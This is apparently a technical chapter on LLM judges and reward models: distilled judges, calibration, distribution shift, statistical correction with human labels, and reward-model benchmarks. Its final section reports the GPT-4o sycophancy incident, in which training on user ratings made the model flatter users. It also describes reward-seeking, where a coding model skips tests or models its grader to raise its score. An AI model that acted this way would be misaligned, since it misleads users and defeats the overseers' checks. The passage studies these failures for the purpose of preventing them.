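Zhu, Wang and Wang report that their student models agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time, and note that people agreed with each other at most 82% of the time on another benchmark. But the 90% figure measures how well the students copied GPT-4, which is easier than predicting people's judgments if GPT-4 is more consistent than people are. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter student, which matched 78.0% of the labels on JudgeLM's own test set and 66.8% of the human labels on another. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so the gap only roughly measures how much of human judgment the student misses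 by copying GPT-4.

Like a reward model trained on human labels, a student can average out its teacher's random errors but not its consistent ones. If the teacher always marks blunt answers as rude, the student learns to do the same, and even 100% agreement with the teacher would not reveal the problem.

Developers can remove an error they already know about. To reduce their students' bias toward the first answer, Zhu, Wang and Wang added a copy of each pair to the training data with the answers and scores swapped. They also found that GPT-4 changed its scores or verdicts on most pairs when given a reference answer, so the labels a student is trained on depend on the information its teacher was given as well as on the choice of teacher.

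FairJudge combines distillation with the training used for reasoning judges. Yang and colleagues restructured JudgeLM-style records to include a rubric, reasoning and a verdict, and trained models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to imitate these records. They then used direct preference optimization to reduce the influence of features such as length and formatting. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward the judge when the scores it gave two answers separately agreed with its choice between them.

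The 8-billion-parameter version matched 76.8% of the human labels on the second test set, compared with 69.6% before training and 74.5% without the reinforcement learning stage. People checked the new benchmark for structural errors and overlap with the training data, but did not revise its verdicts. The method was new in 2026, but its benchmark still relied on older human judgments. Old verdicts are also based on old models' answers, so a student trained on them may do worse on newer answers.

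Some checks don't need a large judge. Kumar and colleagues used a small model that tests whether one statement follows from another. Given the source, it found 92.7% of the errors in answers based on retrieved text, compared with 91.5% for a language-model judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase their sources, it did little better than guessing.

### From a verdict to a threshold

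Many small judges are *policy classifiers*, which make a single decision, such as whether an output breaks a rule. "Policy" here means a written rule, not the model in training. One example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025), which Liu and colleagues describe as classifiers based on handwritten principles that replace human critiques. People contribute mainly by writing the principles. Developers can revise the principles, but they must produce new labels and retrain the classifier before the changes take effect.

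Soft labels help the student recognize borderline cases. Suppose a developer asks the teacher about an output 32 times, and the teacher finds a violation 24 times. A majority vote would label the output a violation, just as if the teacher had found one all 32 times, while a soft label of 75% would show that the teacher's answers were split.

The student's probabilities also need *calibration*, meaning that about 80% of the outputs it scores at 80% should be violations. The training data often distort these probabilities. Suppose half of the training examples are violations, but only 0.5% of real outputs are. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 in the training data. If nothing else differs, the developer must multiply those odds by 0.005/0.995, which gives a probability of about 2%. Because the teacher's labels can be wrong, the developer also needs some human labels from real use to calibrate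 against.

The developer must then choose the score at which to act. The table shows two thresholds for a hypothetical classifier that screens a million outputs, of which 5,000 are violations.

| Threshold | Violations caught | Harmless outputs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,500 (90%) | 9,950 (1%) | 31% |
| High | 4,000 (80%) | 995 (0.1%) | 80% |

The low threshold catches 500 more violations but raises 8,955 more false alarms, so it is worth choosing only if missing a violation is at least 18 times as bad as flagging a harmless output. Neither the teacher nor the student can learn that ratio from the labels, so someone has to set it, and review it when the classifier moves to a new use or the share of violations changes.

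## Reward models and judges on new subjects and newer models

Training against a score pushes a policy toward outputs that nobody rated. Even without such training, a reward model or judge may have to score unfamiliar outputs when a developer uses it on a new subject, a new format or the answers of a better model. The people whose preferences it should predict may also change. Any of these changes can make it less accurate, even though its parameters stay the same.

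### Why held-out pairs from the same source don't show the problem

Developers usually set aside some of their labeled pairs and test the judge on those. Suppose each pair contains a right and a wrong answer to a math problem, and an older model wrote both answers. In 80% of the pairs, the wrong answer has an arithmetic slip, which the judge always catches. In the other 20%, the wrong answer misreads the question, and the judge can only guess. The judge scores 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%.

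Only 20% of a newer model's wrong answers contain a slip, so the same judge's accuracy falls to 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. Testing the judge on ten times as many of the older model's pairs would still give 90%.

Held-out accuracy is the average accuracy across the kinds of pair in one source, weighted by how common each kind is. A new source changes the weights and may add new kinds of pair. New raters can even change which verdict counts as correct for an old pair.

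In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured such a gap. They trained reward models on pairs from a public dataset, pairs generated by a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, or a mixture of the two. Another reward model labeled all the pairs.

| Share of training pairs written by the policy | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
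|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

A developer who tested the first reward model only on the dataset would expect 76.2% but get 58.7% on the policy's answers. A reward model trained entirely on the policy's answers reached 66.0% on them, so the wrong training pairs account for only 7.3 points of the 17.5-point drop. The policy's answers are also harder to tell apart. To measure the effect of a shift, a developer has to keep the test pairs fixed and change the source of the training pairs.

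### Small labelers, larger students and six sources

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) made this comparison for *weak-to-strong* training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one. The setup imitates people supervising models more capable than themselves. The researchers trained a small reward model on half of a dataset's labels, had it label the other half, and trained a larger reward model on those new labels. They paired a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with an 8-billion one, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with an 8-billion one.

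They then tested each large model on its own source and on the other two about the same quality, without giving it any examples from those two. Three of the sources concern helpfulness and three concern harmlessness. The table shows the large Llama model's accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons.

| Training source | Dataset's own labels | Small model's labels | Small model's labels, with anchoring |
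|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 62.7% | 66.6% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 61.2% |

The model trained on the small model's HelpSteer3 labels did little better than guessing here, which its 75.7% score on HelpSteer3's own held-out pairs did not predict. Better HelpSteer3 labels would have helped only partly, since a model trained on the dataset's own labels still scored 11.7 points below one trained on Anthropic's.

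Across all the sources and both model families, students tested on a new source scored 6.4 points below a large model trained on that source's own labels. The gap was still 5.2 points when the students learned from their original source's own labels, so the small model's mistakes added only 1.2 points. With original labels, the loss was much larger for helpfulness (8.4 points) than for harmlessness (2.0 points), as calculated from the accuracies that Le and colleagues report. On one harmlessness source, a Llama model trained on another source scored 96.5%, higher than the 89.3% scored by one trained on the source's own labels.

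*Anchoring* adds a penalty when the larger model's hidden states drift from those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. It is meant to preserve features from pretraining that are useful for judging many kinds of text, which training on a single source can distort. Anchoring lowered the average gap on new sources from 6.37 to 5.45 points and added about 14% to training time in a representative run. In the hardest case in the table, it raised accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 56.8% for early stopping.

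Anchoring removed most of the loss caused by the small model's labels but almost none of the loss caused by the change of source. When the Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3, however, anchoring lowered its accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 59.4% to 56.8%, below that of the small model that had labeled its training data.

### How judges age

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges perform when the answering models improve. Four older models solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style math problems, and five newer or larger ones solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognizing the better model's style. The judge had to choose the right answer in both presentation orders, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

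The researchers trained three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, each in three ways: by imitation, by DPO and by a combination of the two. The table averages the judges' published accuracies on questions they hadn't seen in training.

| Judge | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Trained on older models' answers | 54.5% | 50.9% |
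| Trained on newer models' answers | 53.4% | 55.0% |

All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 3.6 points on average. Singh and colleagues take this as a failure to generalize, but the same judges already scored 3.5 points lower on the newer answers before any training, so those answers seem to be harder to judge. The last column has better evidence that judges become outdated. On the same newer answers, judges trained on newer answers beat those trained on older ones by 4.1 points on average. The gain ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points and was largest for an 8-billion-parameter judge trained with the combined method.

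Judges transferred better to older models than to newer ones. On older models' answers, judges trained on newer answers were only 1.1 points worse on average than those trained on older answers, and some were better. A developer can therefore usually replace the old judge instead of keeping both.

Updating the old judge with one pass over the newer answers worked poorly. The three DPO judges gained 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points on those answers, compared with 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 when trained on newer answers from the start. Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefit of retraining from scratch largely disappears after the update, but the accuracies in their table contradict this. The comparison isn't quite even, because the judges trained from scratch made three passes over the newer answers.

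Judges also scored 4.9 points lower on average on unseen questions than on new answers to questions from their training data, and the largest loss was 10.2 points. Before training, the difference was only 0.3 points, so some of what a judge learns is specific to the questions it trained on. A developer who holds out answers but reuses the questions will overestimate the judge's accuracy on new questions, and should hold out whole questions instead.

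The effects were smaller on multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. All these tasks have known answers, so the results may not carry over to matters of taste. The newest answering model dates from March 2025, and judges built on these data would face much larger differences in ability today.

A judge with no task-specific training can also fall behind the models it assesses. Suppose a judge can correctly answer 70% of a test's questions and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. A stronger model correctly answers those questions and another 20% of the test. On the remaining 10%, both are wrong, and half the time they give the same wrong answer. The judge scores the stronger model at 75% instead of 90%. A weaker model that gets only 50% right, all on questions the judge can answer, would score 65% if it shared half of the judge's mistakes.

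*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on a public benchmark, each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself and underrate more accurate ones, so a real improvement can look smaller than it is. Switching to a newer judge doesn't reliably solve the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a robust gain when moving from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge to a 4-billion one, but no robust gain at any later step up to 32 billion, or between successive releases of another company's models.

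### Training a fresh policy on an old reward

A reward model may have to train a new policy as well as score its answers. In the Atari experiments of 2018, frozen reward models from successful runs often failed to train new policies. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using a simulated running robot. A program labeled clips of the robot's movement according to the true reward. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the first policy trained between batches of labels, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps.

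With more training, the first policy ran better, but new policies trained on its finished reward model ran worse. This is probably because a policy that improves quickly soon produces only good clips, so few comparisons include bad ones. The reward model then learns little about the difference between flailing and a first clumsy step, a distinction that an untrained policy needs in order to start improving. The 2017 Pong experiment had the opposite problem, with labels that covered only poor play.

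A second experiment used a simple grid with two rooms, one of which gave a reward. The first policy stayed in that room, so the labels covered little of the other room, and the reward model sometimes gave places there a very high score by accident. Some fresh policies headed for those places and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models lowered the accidental scores, and every fresh policy then did at least as well as the first. The first policy did about equally well with one reward model or five, so its performance didn't reveal the problem. McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks are simple and that the same remedies may not work at larger scale.

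Language models probably suffer less from this failure, because a fresh policy starts from a fine-tuned model that already writes fluent text. In Wolf and colleagues' repeated rounds of RLHF, restarted policies still improved when the reward model was trained only on the latest labels, though training it on a sample of the same size from all rounds worked slightly better. Developers who plan to reuse a reward model should therefore keep the early labels.

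A different kind of mismatch did more damage in *RewardBench 2* (2025), which tested reward models and also used 17 of them to train policies. All the policies started from the same fine-tuned version of Tülu 3, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The table leaves out three deliberately poor reward models.

| Reward model | Reward-model test score | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
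| Built on Tülu 3, familiar prompts (9 models) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tülu 3, other prompts (2) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct (3) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of benchmarks, so their numbers aren't comparable with each other.)

The Llama-based reward models had the highest test scores and were the best at choosing among the starting policy's own answers, but they were the worst for training it. Checking them on that policy's outputs would therefore not have revealed the problem. Both families descend from the same base model. The result shows that a good scorer can be a poor source of reward for a particular policy, though this is a different experiment from training a second policy on a reward model already used to train a first. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*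 (2024) likewise says that scores on reward-model benchmarks did not predict how good the trained model would be. The failure isn't inevitable, since the Rufus-Air team improved its policy with a ready-made reward model.

Razin and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers, while the speed of training also depends on how far apart it scores the answers the policy tends to write. If those scores are nearly equal, training is slow even when the ranking is perfect. They prove that the time needed to reach a given improvement is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the scores over the starting policy's answers. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times larger. The same reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's poorly, and in their experiments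 the best of four public reward models depended on the starting policy.

### Which changes call for fresh labels

Developers need a small set of newly labeled test pairs whenever the answering model, subject, length or language changes. They should also expect to buy new training labels if the answering model or subject changes, but if only the length or language changes, they can wait for the test result before deciding.

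**A new answering model.** Retraining on newer answers helped all nine math judges. In Razin and colleagues' figures, replacing half the training pairs with the policy's own gave 73% of the accuracy gain from replacing all of them, and lowered accuracy on the old source by only 0.4 points. The new labels don't have to come from people if a program can check the answers, as it could for the math judges.

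*RM-OPD* (2026) describes generative reward models trained on three specialist subjects and then tested on ordinary chat. Their accuracy on chat was 59.4% before training and 58.1% or 61.0% after it, depending on the method, so the specialist labels did almost nothing to help the models judge chat. Some old labels do carry over, since the average loss between harmlessness sources was small, so it makes sense to test existing labels before buying a large new set.

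Le and colleagues' three helpfulness sources differ in both answer length and raters. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how many points a reward model lost by training on the other source's original labels, averaged over both directions and both model families.

| Sources | Average length of preferred answers | Who gave the labels | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback | 389 and 275 tokens | People; GPT-4 | 6.7 |
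| Anthropic and UltraFeedback | 56 and 275 tokens | People; GPT-4 | 6.1 |
| Anthropic and HelpSteer3 | 56 and 389 tokens | People; people | 12.5 |

Transfer was no worse between sources whose answers differed fivefold in length than between sources with a small difference, and it was worst between the two sources labeled by people. Neither length nor the use of an AI rater explains the losses by itself, but the comparison can't isolate any one cause because prompts and instructions also differed. When answer length changes, the new pairs should include many in which the shorter answer is better. A change of raters matters most when the new raters know more about the subject. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that a judge's agreement with people varies with those people's expertise.

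The evidence is thinnest for new languages. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) took reward models trained on UltraFeedback and tested them on French and Spanish translations of the same data. A generative reward model was more accurate than the reward implied by a DPO-style model in 72% of the French comparisons and 89% of the Spanish ones, and tied in the rest. This helps a developer choose which kind of reward model to use in a new language. But French readers may want different things from an answer than the original raters did. A translated dataset can't show that, so native speakers should label the test pairs.

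## Checking a judge against a small human sample

A few hundred new human labels can be used to correct a judge's scores as well as to test the judge. Suppose a judge has marked each of 10,000 outputs from a finished model as good or bad, and people have labeled a random 300 of them. The developer wants to know what share of all the outputs people would call good.

### Correcting for known error rates

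Suppose the judge passes 90% of good outputs and wrongly passes 20% of bad ones. If $\theta$ is the true share of good outputs, the judge's pass rate is

$$p = 0.9\,\theta + 0.2\,(1-\theta) = 0.2 + 0.7\,\theta.$$

An observed pass rate of 69% therefore corresponds to a true rate of (0.69 − 0.2)/0.7, or 70%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel here, but for other models they don't. The same judge would pass 48% of outputs from a model whose true rate is 40%, and 83% from one whose true rate is 90%, so a real gap of 50 points would appear as 35 points.

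Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from a 1978 paper on screening tests. With $q_1$ as the share of good outputs the judge passes and $q_0$ as the share of bad outputs it fails, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In practice the developer has to estimate both rates from the human labels. If $n$ outputs have judge verdicts, and people have labeled $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad ones, the variance of the estimate is about

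$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

Suppose people called 210 of the 300 outputs good, and the judge passed 189 of those and 18 of the 90 bad ones. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the 95% interval would be 70% plus or minus 1.3 points. Because the rates are estimated from 210 and 90 outputs, the interval widens to plus or minus 5.5 points.

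The 300 human labels alone would give 70% plus or minus 5.2 points, so in this case using the judge has made the estimate slightly worse. The correction uses the labels only to learn the judge's error rates, and ignores that 70% of the labeled outputs were good. Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate beats one from human labels alone. In the most favorable case, where both error rates are equal and half the outputs are good, the judge has to be right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on public chatbot comparisons was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

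They also give an example in which about 200 labels bring the full width of the interval below 10 points. But the corrected pass rate in that example is zero, so the interval loses the half that would fall below zero. For the same judge and a true rate of 50%, their formula gives a width of about 18 points.

With very few human labels, estimates of the judge's error rates can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the pass rate and both error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that is plausible given the labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when the method also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence.

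### Adding back the gap between people and the judge

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the same labels more fully. The developer averages the judge's scores over all the outputs, then adds the average human score minus the average judge score in the labeled sample. In the example, the judge passed 69% of all outputs. In the sample, people passed 70% and the judge passed 207 of 300, or 69%, so the estimate is 69 + (70 − 69) = 70%. The method also works with ratings, since it needs only an average difference.

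A refined version multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, which is small if the judge is poor. The best weight here is about 0.67. Suppose the judge had passed 72% of the labeled sample but only 69% of all outputs. The sample would then probably contain a larger share of good outputs than the full set, so the method would lower the human average by 0.67 times the 3-point gap, or about 2 points.

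| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | 69% | ±0.9 points |
| 300 human labels alone | 70% | ±5.2 |
| Error-rate correction | 70% | ±5.5 |
| PPI | 70% | ±4.2 |
| PPI with the best weight | 70% | ±3.8 |

The uncorrected score has by far the narrowest interval, and it leaves out the right answer.

Error-rate correction has an advantage when the developer reuses old labels. Suppose a new model's true rate is 80%, the judge's error rates haven't changed, and the judge passes 76%. The error-rate formula still gives 80%, but adding the old gap of 1 point gives 77%. If the new model's mistakes are harder to spot, as they were for the math judges in the previous section, the error rates change too and both methods need new labels.

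### What the judge's scores are worth in human labels

Suppose the judge has scored so many outputs that its overall average is known exactly. The only remaining uncertainty comes from the labeled sample. With $H$ as the human score, $J$ as the judge's score and $\lambda$ as the weight, the variance per label is

$$\operatorname{Var}(H-\lambda J) = \sigma_H^2 - 2\lambda\operatorname{Cov}(H,J) + \lambda^2\sigma_J^2.$$

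This is smallest at $\lambda = \operatorname{Cov}(H,J)/\sigma_J^2$, where it equals $\sigma_H^2(1-r^2)$. Here $r$ is the correlation between the human and judge scores. Each human label is then worth $1/(1-r^2)$ human labels used without the judge. If $r^2$ is 0.4, that is at most 1.67 labels, however many outputs the judge scores.

If the judge has scored a limited number of outputs, $N$, then $n$ human labels are worth $1/\big(1-r^2(1-n/N)\big)$ times as many labels without the judge. In the example $r^2$ is 0.48, so the 300 labels are worth about 560. If the judge had scored only 1,000 outputs, they would be worth about 450.

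*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduced the evalstats software package and checked these gains in simulations with 1,000 judged items.

| $r^2$ | Gain with unlimited judge scores | Gain in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.06 in the worst case |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.57 on average, 1.36 at the low end |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | about 2.3 |

Arawjo's rule of thumb is a gain of about 1.5 at an $r^2$ of 0.4. Many judges have a lower $r^2$ on matters of taste. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of chatbot comparisons. If its errors were balanced and each side won half the time, $r^2$ would be only 0.13, and even an unlimited number of its verdicts would add only about 16% to the value of the human labels.

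Skipping the correction is risky even when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings on a short scale, tests on uncorrected judge scores found false differences most often when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because a false difference looks certain when the judge has a consistent bias but little random error. In one simulated case, scores from a judge that favored long answers showed no difference between two writing styles. After correction with 15 labeled items per style, the plainer style led by 1.43 points out of 25, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

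Someone with a few hundred labels can follow these steps, adapted from Arawjo's guidance:

1. Adjust the judge's prompt on a separate set of labels. A judge tuned on the correction sample will make fewer mistakes there than elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.
2. Draw the outputs for labeling at random. To compare two models on the same prompts, label both models' answers to each chosen prompt.
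3. Collect at least 30 labels for each model. Evalstats refuses to report a corrected result with fewer than 15.
4. Calculate $r^2$ from the labeled sample. If it is below about 0.2, use the human labels alone.
5. Otherwise apply the correction, however good the agreement looks, and report $r^2$ and the interval with the result.

The usual formulas fail if the developer picks each new comparison after seeing earlier verdicts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference (PPI) to rank models when comparisons are chosen this way.

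### Why a judge no better than the model saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit that matters most for new models. In their setting, every output is right or wrong, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, and people label a random sample of outputs. If the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates, $r^2$ can't exceed 0.5. No unbiased correction can then give a more precise estimate than twice as many human labels would give on their own.

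This is because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model does. Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. At best, the judge catches every wrong answer, and all its mistakes are right answers that it fails. It then fails 200 answers, half of them wrong, and each human label is worth at most 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and fails 50 right ones, each human label is worth at most 1.25.

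The judge grades about 90% of the answers correctly in both cases, so its agreement rate doesn't determine how many human labels it saves. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that passes a random 95% of the model's answers will agree with the truth on about 90% of them and save no labels. A high agreement rate also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Dorner and colleagues show that 85% agreement, without other information, ensures the right order only for models more than 30 points apart.

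They calculated the largest possible savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Gains on MMLU were often much smaller than two, while GPT-4's gain on MT-Bench came close to two for some models. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped, but the gain still didn't reach two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The earlier PPI studies they cite rarely found gains above 50%.

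The judges in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof applies to any judge. If checking an answer is much easier than producing it, a developer can get past the limit. When the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four.

### Why a flawed judge can still train a policy

This limit applies to measuring a model, not training one. A developer measuring quality has to remove the judge's consistent errors, which only human labels reveal, whereas a developer training a policy needs to know which outputs to make more common.

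In the first example, the judge's pass rate was 0.2 + 0.7θ. If its error rates are the same for all kinds of good and bad outputs, a policy that raises the judge's pass rate also raises the true one. The 0.2 is the same for every output and cancels out, while the 0.7 weakens the signal much as a higher KL penalty would. Random mistakes largely average out over millions of outputs, so the judge could train a policy well without any correction. But if its errors depend on something the policy can change, such as length, training leads to overoptimization.

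Some errors even speed up training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyzed a simplified policy with a single prompt. When the outputs share no features, training pushes each one up or down in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. For example, the best answer might have a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others a reward of −1.

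| Mediocre answer's reward | Average reward | Push on the best answer | Push on the mediocre answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | −0.62 | +0.016 | +0.284 |
| −1 (wrong) | −0.98 | +0.020 | −0.004 |

With the correct reward, the policy first moves toward the mediocre answer. As the average reward approaches 0.8, the best answer is still rare and its probability barely rises. With the wrong reward, only the best answer becomes more likely. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by using the wrong reward can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough.

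They also prove that errors on very rare outputs have little effect over a limited training time. The longer the run, the rarer an output must be for this to hold, so the result is consistent with the earlier example in which a rare, overrated answer took over.

Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints at once showed the same effect. If one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could teach the model only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both. In some other cases, only half credit worked.

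### What benchmark scores predict

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one right answer from four. Across 113 reward models, the average score correlated at 0.87 with results in best-of-16 sampling.

The link to reinforcement learning results was much weaker. Both very poor reward models and the highest-scoring ones trained worse policies than decent ones did. As the previous section described, the highest-scoring ones were built on a different model from the policy. The paper therefore advises developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also found that, among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench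 went with worse results after RLHF.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. In reinforcement learning, the gaps between scores matter too. Razin and colleagues tested this by shrinking the gaps in their gold reward while keeping the order. The resulting reward model was 100% accurate but improved the policy more slowly than learned reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of a reward model's scores and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's outputs.

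The negative figure is partly due to the deliberately flattened model. Accuracy still matters, because an average of variance and accuracy did best, at 0.94. One public reward model had the highest variance for every starting policy, and training on it raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate, so the gold reward didn't rise as much. In the first couple of passes, a learned reward trained the policy faster than the gold reward. With longer training, the gains from the learned reward leveled off sooner and could reverse.

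A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. It might correctly prefer a comforting answer, but because the answer used bullet points. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than a point, using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy improved while the other collapsed. On one benchmark, the judge behind the collapse gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the other judge.

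Across the judges Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy. Counting a verdict as correct only when its reasons were also sound raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. These correlations come from a handful of judges, several of which Lai and colleagues had trained themselves. They also used Gemini 3 Pro both to write the reference reasons and to check whether the judges' reasons matched them.

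Shang and colleagues had less success with a larger set of 13 reward models, training four policies with each. They adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that should do no harm. The adjusted measure usually predicted the policies' gains better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A reward model's resistance to exploitation may matter more than its accuracy. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers, while one trained with a 72-billion-parameter model kept its answer lengths much more stable and performed better.

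A benchmark can therefore rule out poor reward models. To choose among the rest, a developer should run short training trials from the actual starting policy and have people judge the results. An AI judge can help if it didn't supply the reward in any of the trials, since a policy learns to exploit the judge that trains it. With 300 human labels per policy and a judge as good as the one in the first example, the margin of error on the difference between two policies is about 5.4 points. About 1,000 labels per policy would narrow it to 3 points.

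## Models that learn to please their grader

A trial with real users can miss a problem if user approval was also part of the reward. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025 with a model it had already released.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

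OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favor agreeable answers, as other human preference labels do.

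Changes that look harmless individually can add up, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main reward takes 0.2 points off a flattering answer, and two new signals each add 0.12. With only one of the new signals, the answer still loses 0.08 points. With both, it gains 0.04, and training starts to make flattery more common. OpenAI published no such figures, and its explanation is a judgment rather than the result of removing one change at a time.

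The model generally did well on offline tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, so the kind of rating that had helped train the model also helped to approve it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

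After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes add a trial phase for volunteers. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

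### Exploiting a flaw or modeling the grader

Agreeable answers scored well, so training made GPT-4o more likely to give them, just as training made lists more common in earlier experiments. The model could become sycophantic this way without any information about ratings.

A model could also earn a high score by working out what its grader checks and then doing that. Here a *grader* is any automated process that scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model or a set of software tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*, meaning that the model represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. A "belief" here is information in the model that changes what it does.

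For example, one coding model might have a habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped. Another looks for whatever the grader measures and skips tests only when that will raise its score. If the developer repairs the grader, the first model's habit no longer raises its score, and further training can remove it. The second model now does the task properly and scores as well as a model that would have done so regardless of the grader. Training acts only on the score, so it doesn't push the second model to change.

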